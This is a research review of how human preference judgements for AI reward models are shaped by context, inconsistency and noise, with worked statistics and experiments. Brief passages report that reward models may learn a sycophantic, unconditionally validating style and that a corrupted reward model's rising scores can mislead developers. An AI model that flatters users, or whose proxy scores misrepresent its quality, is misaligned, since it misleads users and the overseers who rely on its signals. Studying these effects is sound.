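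One researcher decided that the versions were equivalent, which is debatable. One version of the app request asks for "detailed steps", while the other specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses. Someone who rated the first as more harmful may have been responding to that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants.

### Four types of answer

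Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers have different causes and that developers should treat them differently. They distinguish four types of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people answered the same survey question almost at random from one occasion to the next.
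- A constructed preference is one that the person forms while answering.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a failure to read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

In 44 PRISM cases, one person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

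In one example of a non-attitude, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In an example of a constructed preference, someone asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model declined to take sides. The person rated this reply 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at the other. In one example of an artefact, the model just repeated the user's question, and a person rated this 1 and 47.

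The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that the researchers picked because they were inconsistent, not among all annotations. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 matched pairs. But that isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are either, because someone with no opinion can look perfectly consistent by leaving the slider in the middle every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the rate among consistent answers.

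The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. The close link they report between trivial content and non-attitudes is therefore due in large part to how they defined the category. People might in fact have preferences about greetings, since an offer of help can seem warm the first time but tiresome by the third.

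Some of these repeated ratings may have been given on the same occasion. After the opening turn in PRISM, both replies came from the same model, so a person could see two identical replies side by side. Several of the 44 cases involve remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanking the model for its advice. Someone who rated one copy of the reply 100 and the other 50 may only have been marking which one to continue with. The gap would then come from having to choose between them, not from a change of opinion over time.

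Kirk and colleagues had done their own check on identical replies, without selecting for inconsistency. They found 44 cases (a different set from the 44 above) in which two or more models gave the same reply to one person's opening message. The person's ratings of these replies differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different people rated the same reply to the same message, their ratings differed by 35 points on average, so people agreed with themselves much more than with each other. However, the check favours self-agreement, because nearly all of the identical replies were on the screen together and people could easily give them the same rating.

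All of these results also concern ratings, which can change without changing a pairwise judgement. If someone rates two responses 80 and 50 on Monday and 60 and 30 on Friday, both ratings have fallen by 20 points, but the person still prefers the first response by the same margin. When two ratings are close, a shift of only 3 points in one of them can reverse the preference. We therefore can't infer from the rate of inconsistent ratings how often people would reverse a pairwise choice.

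### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes what a group of annotators concludes, using a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly.

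Most annotators' ratios were below 1, so their ratings were not random. But the half with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between ratio and average harm rating across all annotators was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the high-inconsistency annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

It isn't clear how they arrived at that percentage. In the simulations they describe, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two counts. Verdicts should also flip easily in this dataset, because Li and colleagues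 chose prompts that divide people.

More seriously, the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. The requests in PluriHarms range from benign to harmful. Suppose one person gives a low rating to a question about how to avoid self-injury and a high rating to a request for methods of self-injury, while another gives 90 to anything that mentions self-injury. The first person makes a sensible distinction but gets the higher ratio. The second is also the harsher judge, so the measure itself may produce part of the link between consistency and harshness.

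Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined barely predicted the ratio. If the ratio measures something worth removing, developers can't remove it by screening out particular groups of people.

### Could this just be noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that a more flexible statistical model could absorb all this variation. They agree that such models exist, but argue that no single noise term suits all four types. An answer from someone with no opinion contains no preference to recover, while an answer that depends on the wording is still informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

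Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some errors lean in one direction, so they don't average out in large datasets. This is right in principle, and the reactor request is a good example. But their main evidence is that less consistent annotators were more lenient, which has the weakness just described.

Inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and they vary with content and wording, so inattention by a few careless workers can't be the only explanation. Ordinary lapses are still possible, since a careful person may drag the slider to an arbitrary point when asked to rate a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that an extreme non-attitude could look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

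They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that choosing between two responses is sometimes easier than stating an opinion on an abstract issue. They are concerned about contested matters such as political neutrality or emotional support. It is not yet known how common the problem is there, or whether it makes finished AI systems worse.

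### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

Wu tested pairwise choices directly with a method called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many explained at length why they had chosen a face they had turned down.

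Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used. After some choices, Wu showed participants the response they had selected on a new page and asked them why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. The page didn't show the two responses together or label them A and B.

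Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

These people may still have had a preference. To object to a swap, they also had to remember which response said what, trust their memory over the website, and bother to say so. The new page appeared less than a second after the choice, so they had little time to forget, but people can form an overall impression of two unfamiliar texts without remembering the details. Nine participants who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

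The reasons that people wrote are more revealing than the 91%:

| What the written reason referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific enough to trace | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, then, people didn't report a swap but still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. It is hard to see where those reasons came from if nothing about the original response had mattered to them. (AI raters did most of this sorting, followed by a manual check.)

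The 21% who defended the response they had rejected are better evidence that their preference was weak or open to influence. Wu also cites studies of faces and political attitudes in which such false feedback changed people's later choices. But a real preference can still be easy to change. Testing whether the first choices were stable would require showing people the same pairs again without deception, which Wu lists as a next step.

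The 91% figure suggests that people would rarely notice if their choice were recorded as its opposite, and that asking them to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. It doesn't mean that most preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation platforms don't swap people's choices. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for the labels themselves. Many of these pairs may have been hard to choose between, or Wu's participants may have wanted different things from the original annotators.

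### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much unstable labels matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs and trained two reward models on it, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the models' reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, on pairs with unaltered labels.

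The margin fell by half for the smaller model when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model when 33% were wrong. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. If people prefer a response with probability p and a fraction ε of the labels are reversed at random, the data will show

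p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p at 90% and ε at 16%, p′ is 77%. The fitted score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the same response wins. With enough data, the winner of each pair stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Accuracy depends only on the winner, so the smaller gap doesn't affect it.

A smaller margin is therefore not very alarming on its own. If all the gaps shrank by a similar proportion, developers could compensate by giving the scores more weight in training. But with 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the version trained without reversed labels. Much of this change didn't show up in accuracy because some of the new rankings corrected earlier mistakes. The correlation between a response's score and its length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so the model was relying more on a superficial feature.

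Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected from labels that contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores mean. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

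In the experiment most relevant to context effects, Wu reversed particular labels instead of random ones. Wu ranked the pairs by reward margin and reversed either the 30% with the largest margins (the clear cases) or the 30% with the smallest (the close calls). Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal and raised the disagreement to 40%, almost as high as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Wu attributes this to reward models learning most from close calls.

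Context probably has the most influence on close calls too, since someone with a strong preference is harder to sway. But it is unlikely to reverse as many of them as Wu's test, which reversed every close call in the group. An annotator who is nearly indifferent will still give the original answer about half the time. Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overturn comes from AI judges, not from the 50 people. The experiment is therefore more useful as a warning about which labels matter than as an estimate of the damage in real datasets.

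### The annotator's state of mind

Strain on annotators is usually a hidden context. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that AI systems trained on their judgements may learn to respond that way. They propose a way to look for the effects of strain.

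Even a modest shift in judgements could affect the trained model. Suppose that 20% of judgements come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic response. A pair that would otherwise split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. With β at 10, as in the earlier example of training on a reward, this multiplies the odds of the sympathetic response over its rival by about 3.3.

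More annotators wouldn't remove the shift, because it has the same direction whenever it occurs. The shift would exist even if everyone worked alone, but shared working conditions also make the estimate less precise. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent people.

The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers as illustrations. They have no data on how many annotators are under strain or how strain changes their choices. They cite evidence that content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, often work under distressing conditions. They argue that people who compare AI responses may share some of those conditions, but acknowledge that direct evidence about these annotators is limited.

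They make five predictions but have tested none of them. The most direct is that annotators prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing content, which only companies with records on individual annotators can check. Other predictions concern the AI systems. For instance, the sympathetic style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and should fade when they ask neutral questions, but a company might also train for that pattern on purpose.

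A planned pilot would measure the style in three versions of one openly available model, from successive stages of its training. The pilot could show whether the measurements are reliable and whether the style becomes stronger with training. It could not test whether human annotators' distress caused the style, because an AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the relevant stage.

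## Collecting and modelling judgements so that context can be separated out

An analyst can't correct for hidden context, such as which annotators were under strain, however many judgements there are. Researchers can change how they collect judgements so that context varies in a known way or has less influence, or they can include context in the model they fit, but both approaches replace one assumption with another.

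### Shuffling positions and recording them

Suppose an annotator's preference for reply A over reply B is worth a score gap of 0.5, and appearing on the left is worth another 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator picks A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, the fitted gap is 1.5, three times the true value. If the software shuffles the sides but doesn't record them, A wins 60% overall, and the fitted gap is 0.40. If the software also records the sides, the analyst can fit a separate term for position and recover 0.5 exactly.

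With a position term in the model, the analyst assumes only that being on the left adds the same amount to every reply's score, rather than that position makes no difference. This could easily be wrong, since an annotator who is tired of reading may favour the left more when both replies are long. Because the sides are recorded, the analyst can check by fitting the position term separately for long and short replies.

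Shuffling replies without recording their positions can also hide a context effect, because effects in opposite directions cancel out, as they nearly did in the rectangle experiment by Trueblood and colleagues. Shuffling also doesn't remove a bias towards a feature of the reply itself, such as its length, because annotators who favour long replies will favour them on either side of the screen. To measure that bias, a company would have to show annotators short and long versions of the same answer and assume that the extra words add nothing of value.

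### Forming opinions before seeing the options

Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tried to make people less sensitive to context before they chose. They reasoned that context has the most influence while people are still working out what they think of each attribute. So before students chose between two backpacks, for instance, Carlson and Bond told some of them that a backpack may be canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber, but not what either of the two was made of. Other students read only a general description of each attribute.

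Each participant then chose in one of two contexts. For the backpacks, the corners of the page showed either dollar bills or clouds, to suggest price or comfort. For beach holidays, some students circled the booking they would keep and others circled the one they would cancel. For hotels, a decoy was either present or absent.

| Choice | Contexts compared | Description only | Features listed first |
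|---|---|---|---|
| Backpacks (68 people) | Dollar bills / clouds | 47% / 11% | 7% / 29% |
| Holidays (204) | Keep / cancel | 64% / 44% | 64% / 60% |
| Hotels (105) | Decoy / no decoy | 79% / 55% | 75% / 82% |
| Hotels, own list (169) | Decoy / no decoy | 76% / 56% | 61% / 58% |

The figures are the shares of participants who preferred the cheaper backpack, the holiday with moderate features (over one with very good and very bad features) and the target hotel. In the last study, students wrote their own lists of features.

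In all four studies, context made a significant difference only to the students who hadn't seen or written a list. This doesn't quite test whether the list helped, which requires comparing the effects of context with and without one. In the last study, the decoy effect was 20 points without a list and 3 with one, but the difference between these effects has a standard error of roughly 15 points. The case for the method rests on all four studies having results in the same direction.

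The first hotel study has a more basic problem. Without a decoy, 55% of students chose the target after reading the description and 82% after reading the list. The list therefore changed choices by 27 points, slightly more than the decoy did, and left the decoy little room to raise the target's share. The lists also weren't always neutral. The backpack list explained that exposed stitches can chafe and that thick padding protects the wearer. The last study is better evidence, because the students supplied the features themselves and their choices without a decoy hardly changed.

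The method assumes that opinions formed from a list are free of context, which is doubtful when everyone reads the same list. Carlson and Bond accept that consistent answers aren't necessarily better ones. They mention an older study by Wright and Kriewall with a more convincing test, in which some high school seniors thought about their preferences and made a practice choice before answering a survey about colleges. Their answers were better predictors of where they applied than those of students who hadn't prepared. That preparation took much more effort than reading a list, though.

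### Asking for a price

Another way to reduce the influence of context is to change the question. In 22 studies, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, 2026) asked people either to choose between options or to say how much they would pay for each. A decoy usually changed which option people chose, but not which one they would pay more for.

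Their explanation is that people who have to name a price think of what similar things cost elsewhere. Someone pricing a used car recalls other cars of the same model and age, and those comparisons stay the same when the seller adds a decoy. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when the options differ only in features that have little to do with price.

Lee and colleagues tested this with apartments. One was 5 minutes from work and the target was 15 minutes away, while the decoy was 35 minutes away. The second attribute had the values 20, 10 and 8. For some people these were months since the last renovation, which affects rents, and for others they were minutes to the supermarket, which mostly doesn't. The table shows how many of the 1,442 people in the analysis favoured the target over its competitor:

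| Second attribute | Choice, no decoy | Choice, decoy | Price, no decoy | Price, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since renovation | 19% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Minutes to supermarket | 49% | 65% | 48% | 57% |

The decoy raised the target's standing in prices only when the numbers were distances to the supermarket. That 9-point rise was only marginally significant, but a similar experiment found a 14-point rise.

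Some of the difference between choices and prices may come from how the researchers handled ties. They usually dropped people who named the same price for both options, while people who had to choose couldn't declare a tie. So the people whom a decoy could most easily sway may have remained only in the choice group. But in another apartment experiment, which removed ties from both groups, the decoy still raised the target's share from 52% to 73% when people rated how likely they were to choose each apartment, and didn't raise it when they named prices.

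Prices may not measure the same preference as choices. In one experiment, people considered a four-star restaurant five minutes away and a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away. Without a decoy, 30% chose the five-star restaurant and 91% would pay more for dinner there. With a decoy, the figures were 52% and 92%. The prices were steadier than the choices, but they favoured a restaurant that most people didn't choose without the decoy. Perhaps people thought the dinner was worth more but didn't want the drive.

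An analyst who uses prices therefore has to assume that outside comparisons reflect what the person values, not just what the market charges. Lee and colleagues found that people would pay less for apartments than they thought the apartments would rent for. But both amounts were higher for the larger apartment, so a person's willingness to pay less than the expected rent doesn't show that the ranking is their own.

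The claim also covers only the order of the prices, not their size. Gao and Jung's *All Roads Lead to Rome?* reports five studies with 2,941 people in which questions that should in theory give the same price gave different ones. People named lower prices when they went through a list of prices than when they could write any number. The Journal of Marketing's *How Much Are You Willing to Pay for a Product or Service?* criticises open questions because they don't tell people what to compare the product with. But Lee and colleagues think prices are steady because people supply those comparisons themselves.

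Few annotators know a market price for a warmer or more cautious chatbot reply, so this theory gives no reason to expect that asking for prices would make their judgements less dependent on context.

### Comparing only the features that stand out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, keep ordinary pairwise judgements and change the model. They assume that a person has a fixed weight for every feature but, when comparing two options, uses only the few features on which those two differ most. The probability of choosing i over j is then

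P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

g = sum over the features in use of w_k × (x_ik − x_jk)

where w_k is the weight of feature k and x_ik is option i's value on it. The analyst sets how many features people use. If they use all of them, this is a Bradley–Terry model in which each score is a weighted sum of features.

The three flights from the earlier three-attribute example show how fixed weights can produce a cycle. Suppose that the traveller's weights are 6 for cheapness, 5 for speed and 3 for comfort:

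| Flight | Cheapness | Speed | Comfort | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Suppose also that the traveller compares each pair only on the feature that differs most. For P and Q, that is cheapness, where P leads by 0.2, so g is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the traveller chooses P 77% of the time. Q and R differ most on speed, and the traveller chooses Q 73% of the time. R and P differ most on comfort, and the traveller chooses R 65% of the time. P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, although the totals rank P first and R last.

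An analyst who knows which feature the traveller used for each pair can recover the feature weights. The log odds of choosing P over Q are 1.2, and dividing by the difference of 0.2 in cheapness gives that feature a weight of 6. The same calculation gives weights of 5 and 3 for the other two pairs, and the weights then give the full ranking.

To separate out context, the analyst must know every feature's value and the rule that selects the features. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are then identified if and only if the pairs' differences on their selected features together span the feature space. If comfort were never selected, for example, its weight could be anything, and if it were selected only rarely, estimating its weight would take a great many judgements.

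The selection rule is the assumption most likely to fail. In the attention model described earlier, in which people spend longer on small differences, the same three flights produce a cycle in the opposite direction. An analyst who applied Bower and Balzano's rule to those choices would get a negative weight for every feature and conclude that the traveller wants expensive, slow and uncomfortable flights.

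The model also assumes that the true ranking is the one a person would give when using every feature. Bower and Balzano could partly check this with judgements of how compact US legislative districts are, because people had both compared districts in pairs and ranked larger sets. Of 48 sets of three districts with clear majorities, none formed a cycle, but 17 broke a stricter consistency rule. Under that rule, if most people choose A over B and B over C, the share choosing A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two majorities.

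The model was trained on 5,150 pairwise judgements, and its ranking was compared with people's own using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It scored higher than the version that uses every feature on six of seven test sets (0.48 against 0.20 on one of them) and lower on the seventh (0.14 against 0.20). On a dataset of judgements about shoes, it predicted choices no better than the ordinary model.

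This is decent evidence that people use fewer features when they compare pairs. But the researchers used some of the full rankings to decide how many features the model should select, so the pairs alone weren't enough. Ranking many districts at once is also a context, and it may distort judgements in its own way.

### Letting the score depend on the other options

A more flexible model doesn't specify how context works. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, use neural networks to learn which options people select from a set. They call a choice function context-dependent if it selects x but not y from one set and y but not x from another, when both sets contain both options. One of their models gives option x this score when the other options are C:

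U(x, C) = U₀(x) + average of U₁(x, y) over every y in C

U₀ depends only on the option, and U₁ is how much the presence of y helps x. In one of their examples, U₀ is 0.1 for option a and 0.2 for option b. With the formula above, a scores 0.60 and b scores 0.50 when the third option is c. When the third option is d, a scores 0.40 and b scores 0.55, so the order reverses.

The choices don't identify U₀, so it can't be read directly as the latent preference with context removed. If we add 0.3 to U₀ for option a and subtract 0.3 from every other option's contribution to a's utility, every prediction stays the same, but a now has a higher U₀ than b. To interpret U₀ as a preference, an analyst has to decide which context counts as neutral, which can't be inferred from the choices.

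Pairwise data make this worse. If U₁ is unrestricted, the model can reproduce any set of percentages, including cyclic ones, so no pairwise judgements could be evidence against it.

A year later, Bower and Balzano proposed a more restricted version of the same idea. Their model has far fewer parameters, and the data can determine its single set of weights if the selection rule is right. They hope to learn the selection rule from data as well, which would remove the model's strongest assumption but might bring back some of the ambiguity.

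### When response times reveal a preference

These models also assume something about noise, usually that it is equally likely to favour either option. Suppose on 60% of days the traveller finds flight A better by 1, and on the other 40% finds flight B better by 3. The traveller chooses A 60% of the time but on average values B more, by 0.6. Without an assumption about the noise, a majority of choices for A doesn't show that the traveller values A more on average.

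Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that data on response times can replace that assumption, provided people answer faster when the difference in value is larger. There is a lot of evidence that they do. In this example, the traveller would choose B quickly and A slowly, which would be a warning that the noise is lopsided.

Let p be the share of choices that go to A. Let F_A(t) be the share of A choices made within t seconds, and F_B(t) the same for B. The traveller values A at least as much as B on average if

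F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every t

The condition is that, whatever time limit we pick, the traveller has chosen A at least as often as B by then. Suppose A gets 60% of the choices, and the traveller makes 40% of the A choices and 50% of the B choices within three seconds. By then, 24% of all choices have gone to A and 20% to B, so the condition holds at three seconds even though the B choices are a little faster.

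In the proof, an answer within t seconds means the difference in value was at least some size d. So the condition means that, for every d, differences of at least d favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average difference is the chance that A leads by more than d minus the chance that B does, added up over every d. None of these terms is negative, so the average isn't either.

If the condition fails, we can't conclude anything, including that the traveller prefers B. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always holds when the noise is symmetric and larger differences give faster answers, so an analyst who is right to assume symmetric noise loses no conclusions by checking response times.

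With symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a traveller usually chooses flight Z over both X and Y. For each rival, we find the time by which Z has won as many choices as that rival wins in total. If Z wins 60% of choices against X, then X wins 40%, so this is the time by which the traveller has made the fastest two-thirds of the Z choices. If Z wins 80% against Y, it is the time by which the traveller has made the fastest quarter of them. If the time is later against X, then X is closer to Z in value, so the traveller prefers X to Y.

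Applying the condition takes many timed judgements of the same pair, and AI developers often have only one. Pooling judgements from different people is risky, because a fast reader who prefers B will make B choices look like strong preferences. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) adapts the approach to group preferences in surveys and includes a way to measure response biases.

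### Ranking judgements by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times in a way that suits ordinary annotation data. It groups judgements with similar recorded contexts, such as the same annotator or texts of similar length, and compares response times only within each group, without modelling how context affects them.

Each group's judgements are then ranked from fastest to slowest, and the method treats the fastest as the strongest preference. The reward model learns to give larger score gaps to judgements higher in the ranking. A dummy entry with a gap of 0 goes at the bottom, so that the winning response in each pair should also outscore the loser. If a group has two judgements, with a gap of g₁ for the faster and g₂ for the slower, training raises the probability

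exp(g₁) / [exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1] × exp(g₂) / [exp(g₂) + 1]

With only one judgement in the group, this becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

In simulations where response times depended on score gaps, ResponseRank matched the performance of a Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times gave poor results when Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of AI responses with judgements from 227 crowdworkers. They suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as justifying their choices, obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

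The method did better when it used the level of agreement among each pair's four annotators instead of the times. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, was then 3.0 points higher than Bradley–Terry's. Using the annotators' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could be chance. Even random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's own test data, so some of the improvement there came from a side effect of the training method. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2.

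The gain from annotator agreement shows that knowing which judgements are clear-cut helps a reward model predict other judgements. The model may still not have separated preference from context, because four annotators who share a taste for long replies will also agree with each other.

### Context also changes response times

ResponseRank assumes that faster responses mean stronger preferences within each group, which is a weaker assumption than comparing everyone's times directly would require. But grouping deals only with recorded context, and unrecorded context can change response times too. In a follow-up experiment by Carlson and Bond, 89 students rated features of holiday destinations after each had seen a random half of the features. They took 4.41 seconds on average to rate the familiar features and 4.55 seconds to rate the others. Because the selection was random, this small difference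 came from exposure.

The theorem by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doesn't solve this problem either, because it concerns the average value people place on the options when they choose, which includes any steady push from context. Suppose a traveller values A 1 unit more than B, but a decoy pushes them 2 units towards B. They will choose each option as often and as fast as someone who values B 1 unit more than A and isn't affected by the decoy.

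Response times can even make a mistaken inference look safer. In the earlier example of annotators and headings, the reply with headings won 60% of the judgements only because most annotators didn't read the other reply. Reading one reply takes less time than reading two, so the reply with headings would be ahead at every time limit. An analyst would conclude that annotators preferred it, although everyone who read both replies chose the other.

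## Which claims about preferences the data can support

Whether the data are good enough depends on what the analyst wants to claim. In the example of the reply with neat headings, most annotators never read the other reply, and the one with headings won 60% of the judgements. That figure predicts what the same annotators would pick on the same screen again much better than what they would pick if the screen made them read both replies. It is even weaker evidence of which reply is more useful to them.

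### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that the same kind of people, shown the same pairs in the same way, will keep making the same choices. To support it, we need only enough judgements and a setting that stays the same. The people needn't have any preferences, since someone who always clicks on the left is also easy to predict.

To predict choices in a new setting, the analyst also has to account for the setting's effect on them, for example by modelling it or by assuming there is none.

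A claim that a person prefers A to B is about what causes their choices, as well as how often they choose A. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring something if the thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A perfect forecast of left-clicks doesn't meet this standard, but the standard is still fairly easy to meet. In the earlier example of annotators who favour long replies, quality did affect the choices, so the judgements would count as valid measurements of quality even though length had more influence and reversed the order. Inferring a ranking therefore also requires that nothing else influences the choices more than the preference does.

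Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about noise, or suitable response times in place of one. If the noise is symmetric, someone who chooses A over B more than half the time values A more on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that if the noise also has the same shape for every pair, choice shares can be used to rank options that nobody has compared. For example, someone who chooses Z over X 60% of the time and Z over Y 80% of the time must value X more than Y on average. Such assumptions can decide the result. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention a dataset that counted against the standard theory of choice under risk when the analysts assumed equal noise in every choice, but not when they let the noise vary.

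Measuring how much better one reply is than another requires a unit of measurement as well as a ranking. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two comparisons that would both split nearly 100 to 0. In the first, the replies are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because wins and losses don't determine whether a large improvement on one prompt outweighs several small ones on others.

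Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to swap the worse reply for the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. So the amounts contain information that the choices lack, though a model trained on amounts ought to be better at predicting amounts. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum also propose dividing each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which removes differences between people in how much they care about the replies.

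The strongest claims are about what is good for a person or what the person values. A smoker may choose cigarettes over gum every time and still wish they didn't. Inferring what is good for the smoker from these choices requires a further premise about which of the smoker's attitudes count. Carlson and Bond write that an ideal method would produce preferences that don't depend on irrelevant context and that maximise long-run satisfaction. They dealt only with context in their experiments with backpacks and hotels, and they call stable answers across a group "necessary but insufficient" evidence of latent values.

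Data can support a later claim in the list without supporting an earlier one. For example, an auction bid can reveal how much someone will pay today without predicting what they would pay next week. But evidence for an earlier claim never establishes a later one by itself.

### One pair in two layouts

Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time in one layout and 45% in another. With equal numbers of judgements from each, the pooled share is 60% and the fitted score gap is 0.41. The gaps within the layouts are 1.10 and −0.20, so 0.41 describes neither of them. It also depends on how often the company used each layout:

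| Judgements from the first layout | A's pooled share | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.94 |

A ranks first if more than a sixth of the judgements come from the first layout. A change in the company's schedule could therefore reverse the ranking without anyone changing their mind.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to two groups. The usual requirement is measurement invariance, which means that the quantity of interest must relate to the answers in the same way in each group (Borsboom, 2006, *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*). Borsboom gives the example of a test of mental functioning that asks patients to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version is easier to say, so Spanish speakers do better on that question than English speakers with the same mental functioning.

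The two layouts can take the place of the two groups. The score gap in each layout is then

gap = a × v + b

where v is how much more the annotators value A than B, a is how strongly that difference affects their choices, and b is the layout's own push towards A. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a paper on survey measures of human values, describes levels of invariance that correspond roughly to the parts of this formula. Metric invariance means that a is the same in both settings, so a given difference in value has the same effect on the gap. Scalar invariance means that b is the same as well.

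If neither layout pushed people towards A or B, b would be 0 and both gaps would have the same sign as v. The gaps have opposite signs, so at least one layout must be pushing people towards an option, but we can't tell which layout from the percentages. With a set to 1, v is 1.10 if the first layout is neutral and −0.20 if the second is. This assumes that v is the same in both layouts, but if people form their opinions while answering, there may be no single v.

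Now suppose the shares are 75% and 70%. The gaps are 1.10 and 0.85, and A comes first however the company mixes the layouts. Random clicking could cause this drop without the second layout pushing anyone toward B. If a fifth of the annotators clicked at random in that layout, 75% would fall to 70%. Random clicking can't bring the share below 50%, so it couldn't explain a fall from 75% to 45%.

An analyst can report that A ranks above B in both layouts, with a gap of about 0.85 to 1.10. This range doesn't cover a third layout, which might have a larger effect than either. It also doesn't account for any effect that the two layouts share.

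Borsboom argues that how much a bias matters depends on the size of the effect a researcher is looking for. A layout effect of 0.25 is small beside a gap of about 1, but it could easily reverse a gap of 0.1. Insisting on perfect invariance makes little sense, because two real settings almost never have exactly the same effect, and with enough data an analyst will find the difference.

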